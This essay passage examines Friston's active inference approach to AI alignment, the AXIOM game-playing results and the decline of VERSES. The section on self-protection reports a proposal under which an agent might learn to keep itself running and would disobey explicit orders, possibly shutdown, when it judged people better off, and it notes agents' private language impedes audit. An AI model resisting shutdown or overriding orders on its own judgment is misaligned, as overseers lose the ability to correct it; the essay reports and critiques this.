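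They remain optimistic and cite the human body as an example of many simple intelligences working together. The example is a poor fit for a network that is supposed to protect individuals, because a healthy body regularly destroys its own cells for the good of the whole.

### Learning what people want

Da Costa and colleagues make a more direct proposal. Their agent would learn a model of the world that includes other people's models of it. In active inference, those models contain people's preferences, which the agent would infer from what people observe and do, and then act to fulfil. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they look for the generative model that best explains a patient's choices. Inferring preferences is much easier if the agent can assume that others are like itself, but a machine that deals with people usually can't assume that.

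The paper defines a person's well-being as ln P(d), the logarithm of the evidence for that person's generative model, where d is the data the person has, and defines harm as the negative of this quantity. Roughly, people do well when life goes as their model predicts, and an AI system is aligned with them when its conduct is probable under that model. Da Costa and colleagues recognize that this criterion is too broad, since a rock at rest also behaves as everyone expects but helps nobody. The definition of well-being is also a problem, because someone long used to ill-treatment may find kindness surprising, and kindness would then count as harm. A defender could reply that some expectations, such as warmth and food, are too deep for anyone to lose, but the AI system would have to distinguish these from habits acquired under bad conditions.

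As an illustration, the paper expresses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in these terms. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In the notation used earlier, the agent looks for the action u with the lowest value of

G(u) = D[Q(h | u) ‖ P(h)] − E[ln P(o | h)]

Here h is the harm to the person, and the designer chooses a P(h) that makes low harm much more probable than high harm. Because the agent minimizes risk, it tends to avoid actions that would probably hurt the person. Because it also minimizes ambiguity, it has a reason to ask how the person is.

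Da Costa and colleagues say that minimizing expected free energy makes agents cautious, because they avoid outcomes that their preferences treat as improbable. But this produces caution only if the designer has already judged correctly how bad a disaster would be. For example, an agent's prior preferences might give a good result a probability of about 70% and a mediocre one about 30%. The agent can either accept a certain mediocre result or take a gamble with a 90% chance of a good result and a 10% chance of disaster, with zero ambiguity either way. If the designer gave disaster a probability of one in a hundred, the expected free energy is 1.20 for the mediocre result and 0.47 for the gamble. Lower is better, so the agent gambles. If the designer gave disaster a probability of one in a million, the gamble's expected free energy rises to 1.38, and the agent chooses the mediocre result.

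When several people are involved, the designer also has to decide how to weigh harm to one against harm to another. The designer could treat everyone equally and independently, but Da Costa and colleagues regard the choice as an ethical and societal question beyond the scope of their paper. The agent also looks only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, so it may not protect people from dangers they fail to foresee.

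Da Costa and colleagues also consider whether alignment needs any of this modelling. Gut bacteria generally get along with their host, presumably without a theory of its mind. The researchers suggest studying free-energy equilibria. These extend the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, to agents with limited reasoning ability. They hope that designers could build agents that bring a whole group closer to such an equilibrium. However, an arms race can be a Nash equilibrium, so stability does not guarantee that the members of a group are doing well.

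All this is still theoretical. Da Costa and colleagues offer the laws as a way to think about alignment and do not recommend implementing them. They say the ability to represent agents whose generative models differ from one's own "remains to be developed".

### Would such a machine protect itself?

Since self-evidencing serves an agent's continued existence, one might expect a machine built on it to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Friston's language can suggest this, as when he described the boundary of a living body in *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies* as something that "you spend your entire life seeking evidence for and preserving".

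But describing a program as self-evidencing does not make it want to survive. Engineers build agents that act on particular preferences, and the agent that solved the Tower of Hanoi had no representation of its own shutdown. If designers include shutdown in an agent's model, they can make the agent expect to stop when asked, so that it would gather evidence for its model by stopping. Wen also expects the drive to minimise surprise to make agents responsive to correction.

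Self-protection can still arise as a means to something else. Asimov's Third Law tells a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two laws. Da Costa and colleagues do not build this law in, because they think an agent that wants to prevent harm might learn it after noticing that it must exist to help. They expect the agent to learn the Second Law, obedience, in a similar way, since disobedience causes harm as they define it. But they add that the agent would do what makes people better off even if this meant disobeying their explicit orders. An order to shut down could be one of those. As a precaution, they suggest limiting what the agent can do until it understands well enough what benefits people. Any capable agent with lasting aims may have a reason to keep itself running, and active inference does not remove that reason.

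### Learning alongside people

In the 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues called sympathetic and shared intelligence "a responsible and desirable path" for AI. By August 2025, Friston was more guarded. Pezzulo and colleagues wrote that year that designers should address alignment early, especially in systems that learn by acting on the world. They favoured training embodied AI at least partly through continuing interaction with people. Machines trained this way might also acquire human norms, though they would perhaps lack some superhuman abilities.

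They presented this as a hypothesis, which researchers have hardly explored and which may not be feasible or effective. They also warned that fluent conversation can give an illusion of alignment, because people readily assume that a machine that talks like them also understands the world as they do.

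## What has been built and tested

The white paper included a timetable, so readers can check the programme against the calendar. Friston and colleagues modelled it on the technology readiness levels that NASA and others use to track engineering projects. Stage S0, "systemic intelligence", is the AI of the time, including deep learning. They expected active inference to supply the rest:

| Stage | What it adds | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
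|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, sentient | Plans that seek both information and preferred outcomes | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans based on what the agent will believe after acting | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Recognition of the dispositions of users, other AI and itself | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4, shared | A collective of S3 agents and their users | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

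It is unclear whether the deadlines count from December 2022, when the paper first appeared, or from 12 January 2024, the date on the current version. S3 was therefore due in either December 2024 or January 2026, and S4 is due in either December 2030 or January 2032.

Friston and colleagues equate S2 with what people usually call artificial general intelligence, yet they rate its proof of principle as already established, citing a 2017 paper. Nobody had built a general intelligence by 2017, so the label implies far more than the definition requires. Small simulated agents do plan by predicting what they will believe after they act, but no active inference system has come close to general intelligence. S3 is late by either standard, since the ability to represent agents whose models differ from one's own was still undeveloped when Da Costa and colleagues wrote about it in 2024.

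### Three sentinels

The main experiment on belief sharing is a simulation in *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024). Three agents sit back to back, like birds watching for a predator, while a visitor stands still or circles them through nine possible locations. Each agent sees about a third of the horizon and can glance left or right. An agent can tell friend from foe only when the visitor is close, and it has to infer movement from successive positions.

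At every step, each agent broadcasts its probabilities for the visitor's location, distance and friendliness. A confident agent influences the others more than an unsure one. Agents do not receive their own broadcasts, so they cannot count their own messages twice. But they share conclusions, which include their prior beliefs, so the double counting that Çatal and colleagues found remains possible.

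In the episode the researchers describe, the visitor circled the group for eight steps. Without communication, the third agent was unsure of the visitor's location until it saw the visitor at step five. With communication, it knew by step three, because the first agent had seen the visitor at the start and reported it. Communication almost always helped, but at one step it made the first agent do slightly worse. Friston and colleagues suggest that the other two agents had distracted it.

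Those agents began with a common language. In the next experiment, a "child" that saw and heard the same things as one of the agents learned the language almost completely in 32 episodes. The researchers then replaced the adults one by one with children who had learned this way, and the language barely changed. They also started three agents with no language. After about 128 episodes the agents used nearly the same words for the same locations, and after 512 they had a separate word for almost every location, although two neighbouring locations shared one. The method guarantees that each agent will favour unambiguous words, so the finding is that the agents settled on the same ones.

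Communication also helped with learning to see. A novice that could not interpret what it saw caught up with two experienced agents after about 64 episodes if it could hear them, but still had not caught up after 512 if it could not.

These are clear demonstrations of a mechanism under favourable conditions. All three agents had the same model of how the world works and the same frame of reference, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of learning requires agents to be very similar. The agents also had no conflicting preferences and looked around only to gain information, so none had a reason to lie or to take something another wanted. The simulation tested whether agents that already agree on everything important can pool what they see, but it did not test safety.

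One result counts against the case for safety. The agents developed a different language from the one in the earlier simulations, and agents from the two groups could not have understood each other. Friston and colleagues present this as an advantage for privacy, because outsiders cannot decipher such a "private code" without access to the shared beliefs, but anyone trying to audit the agents would also need that access.

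Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) cites both the sentinel paper and the warning about double counting.

### AXIOM

The best evidence about single agents comes from AXIOM, a game-playing system that VERSES researchers and university colleagues described in May 2025 (Heins, Van de Maele et al., *AXIOM*). They wanted to combine the efficiency of active inference with the flexibility of deep reinforcement learning. They admit that earlier active inference models had mostly been built by hand, each for one small task.

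AXIOM uses no neural network. It is built on the assumption that a scene consists of objects, and it learns about them with four linked models. The first groups pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a size. The second sorts the objects into types. The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that can apply to any object. The fourth uses the player's action and what is nearby to predict which motion comes next and whether a reward will follow.

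Each model starts small and grows. When a new observation y arrives, AXIOM calculates how well each existing component of the model explains it. It adds a new component if the best of these scores is lower than

ln p₀(y) + ln α

Here p₀(y) is the probability that an empty component would assign to the observation, and α sets how readily the model grows. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also checks for components of the last model that it can merge. For example, if it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging these events can teach it that a ball hitting the bottom anywhere loses points. To choose its moves, it simulates several possible futures and selects those that promise reward and information.

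The researchers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games they designed for the test with help from a language model. Each game uses plain coloured shapes and gives the player 10,000 steps. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs. Its last two columns show results for AXIOM without the information term in its planning and for AXIOM without merging.

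| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No information term | No merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
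| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. Heins and colleagues write that it did as well as or better than the other two in every game, but its average was lower than both of theirs in Cross and Drive. Its lead was very large in Gold and Hunt, but in Impact the results varied so much between runs that the lead means little.

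The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, fit the theory less well. Merging clearly matters in Gold and Hunt. But without the information term, AXIOM scored higher on average in eight of the ten games, though most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This term is the curiosity that Friston regards as essential to an agent. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity led AXIOM into situations where it gained information but lost points. In a longer game, that information might have helped it make up the lost points, so the result does not refute the general case for curiosity, but it does mean that curiosity contributed little to AXIOM's success in these games.

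AXIOM's built-in assumptions about objects probably explain more. The researchers chose games that fit those assumptions, with a few distinct objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. They confirmed that BBF and DreamerV3 eventually improved on games where those two systems had seemed to learn nothing. Another version of AXIOM, with the distance at which objects interact set by hand, scored higher than the standard version in nine games. Heins and colleagues name the hand-built assumptions as the main limitation and leave Atari games and Minecraft for future work.

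AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, far faster than either, but planning took another 252 to 534 milliseconds. BBF does no planning and took 135 milliseconds in all, so AXIOM took at least twice as long per step as BBF. AXIOM was about two to four times as fast as DreamerV3.

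None of this work tested safety, but two results are relevant to it. People can read parts of AXIOM's model directly. In the game Impact, the researchers could plot where on the screen AXIOM predicted it would lose points. This supports the white paper's claim that explicit models are easier to inspect, at least when the model describes a few coloured shapes. Nobody tested whether an auditor could use such a plot to find a dangerous fault. In another game, Explode, the researchers changed the objects' shape or colour halfway through. AXIOM coped with new shapes, but it treated recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score dropped temporarily.

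AXIOM also pursued the reward that each game supplied. Its results therefore cannot be used to test one of Friston's main arguments for the approach, that an agent balancing many preferences is safer than one maximising a reward.

### What VERSES claimed

The company's publicity was less careful than the paper. In a 2025 newsletter, VERSES compared AXIOM only with DreamerV3 and left out BBF. It advertised AXIOM as 39 times faster, a much larger ratio than the paper's times per step imply, apparently because it also counted the steps each system needed to learn, which it put at 3,175 for AXIOM and 24,207 for DreamerV3. The newsletter quoted a researcher at an outside firm, Soothsayer, who said the firm had "validated the claims" of significant gains, but gave no scores or methods from that evaluation.

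In a column in the same issue, Friston credited the research team with AXIOM and singled out its ability to choose actions that help it learn as a "key advance". Removing that ability raised the average score in most of the games.

VERSES's commercial product was Genius, software meant to help businesses make predictions and decisions under uncertainty. To promote it, VERSES (2024) compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview at Mastermind, a game in which the player has ten guesses to find a hidden code of four pegs, each in one of six colours. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs are right in both colour and position and how many are right only in colour. Genius solved all 100 games in just over five minutes on a laptop, at an estimated cost of five cents. o1-preview solved 71, took 12.5 hours and cost $263. In VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*,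 DeepSeek's R1 solved 45.

The comparison shows little about active inference. There are only 1,296 possible codes, and VERSES says that after each hint Genius recalculated the probabilities of all the codes still possible. An ordinary program can do the same, but VERSES did not include one as a baseline. Donald Knuth published a method in the 1970s that never needs more than five guesses, while Genius averaged 5.6. The tests showed that two language models of the time were slow and unreliable at a task that suits a small program. They did not test whether Genius was safe, or whether it could handle a problem without being given the rules.

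In the December 2024 announcement, the company's chief technology officer also promised results on "Atari 10k". Five months later, the AXIOM paper used simpler games that the researchers had designed themselves.

### The end of VERSES's AI work

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. On 19 December 2023, VERSES published a letter in *The New York Times* asking OpenAI to honour this promise and help VERSES (VERSES, 2023). Gabriel René, the chief executive of VERSES, signed the letter, but Friston did not.

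In VERSES's *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, René claimed a "significant internal breakthrough" that allowed active inference agents to work at scale and often to surpass deep learning, but he offered no results to support this. He also wrote that such agents have a natural drive to harmonise with others and form "healthy, stable ecosystems", although he and his co-authors had warned in the white paper that agents can also settle into predator-prey relationships.

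The company launched Genius commercially in 2025, but money soon ran short. In November, VERSES (2025) announced layoffs, furloughs and deferred executive salaries, along with financing of a notional 14 million Canadian dollars, of which the first instalment was 700,000. In early 2026, the company announced in a statement carried by Stockwatch that it would cut about half the remaining jobs. René and his co-founder Dan Mapes resigned in February, for what VERSES called personal reasons.

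AXIOM was still in development at that point. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* reports that VERSES was applying it to simulated robots and to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on which language models later did well. The summary gives no score for either.

On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would cease AI research and development. It cited its limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product and the time it would need to earn revenue. David Scott, who had taken over from René, said that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. The company accepted Friston's resignation without giving a reason for it. Its president and its chief technology officer also resigned, over disagreements with the board, including one about unpaid wages.

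This is weak evidence against active inference. Companies with sound methods run out of money, and by the end VERSES was concentrating on financial services, where sales depend on much besides the theory of agency. Only the state of the product bears on the technology, and the product's failure could reflect poor engineering or too little time. That failure does count against René's claim in 2023 that the company already knew how to build such agents at scale.

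The consequences are more serious for Friston's proposed network, because VERSES had employed many of the people working on it, written much of its software and promoted the standard its members were to use to communicate. The standard still exists, as does the code the researchers released for AXIOM and its games. But such a network needs many participants before it is useful to any of them, and it has lost the company that was trying to recruit them.

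### Who is carrying on

Friston and the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran founded Stanhope AI in 2023 as a spin-out from University College London and King's College London. The company develops adaptive AI for the physical world. Paladin Capital Group's *Funding supports development of adaptive artificial intelligence for the physical world* reports interest from defence and aerospace organisations and plans for field trials in 2026. This is an investor's account and contains no test results. If defence becomes a major use, whose preferences the agents pursue will matter more than it did for games.

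Maxwell Ramstead, the white paper's second author, helped to write the timetable and co-founded Noumenal Labs. In the abstract for his 2026 *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* at the University of Twente, he described the free energy principle as potentially "extremely useful" but conceded that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype".

Friston has continued to write and speak about minds and machines. He co-wrote *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on embodied and social intelligence in humans, AI and robots. In July 2026, a month after VERSES announced his resignation, *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine* (Prakash and Friston, 2026) again contrasted brains with machines, for a general audience. UCL (2026) listed him as a speaker at a symposium on minds and machines that November.
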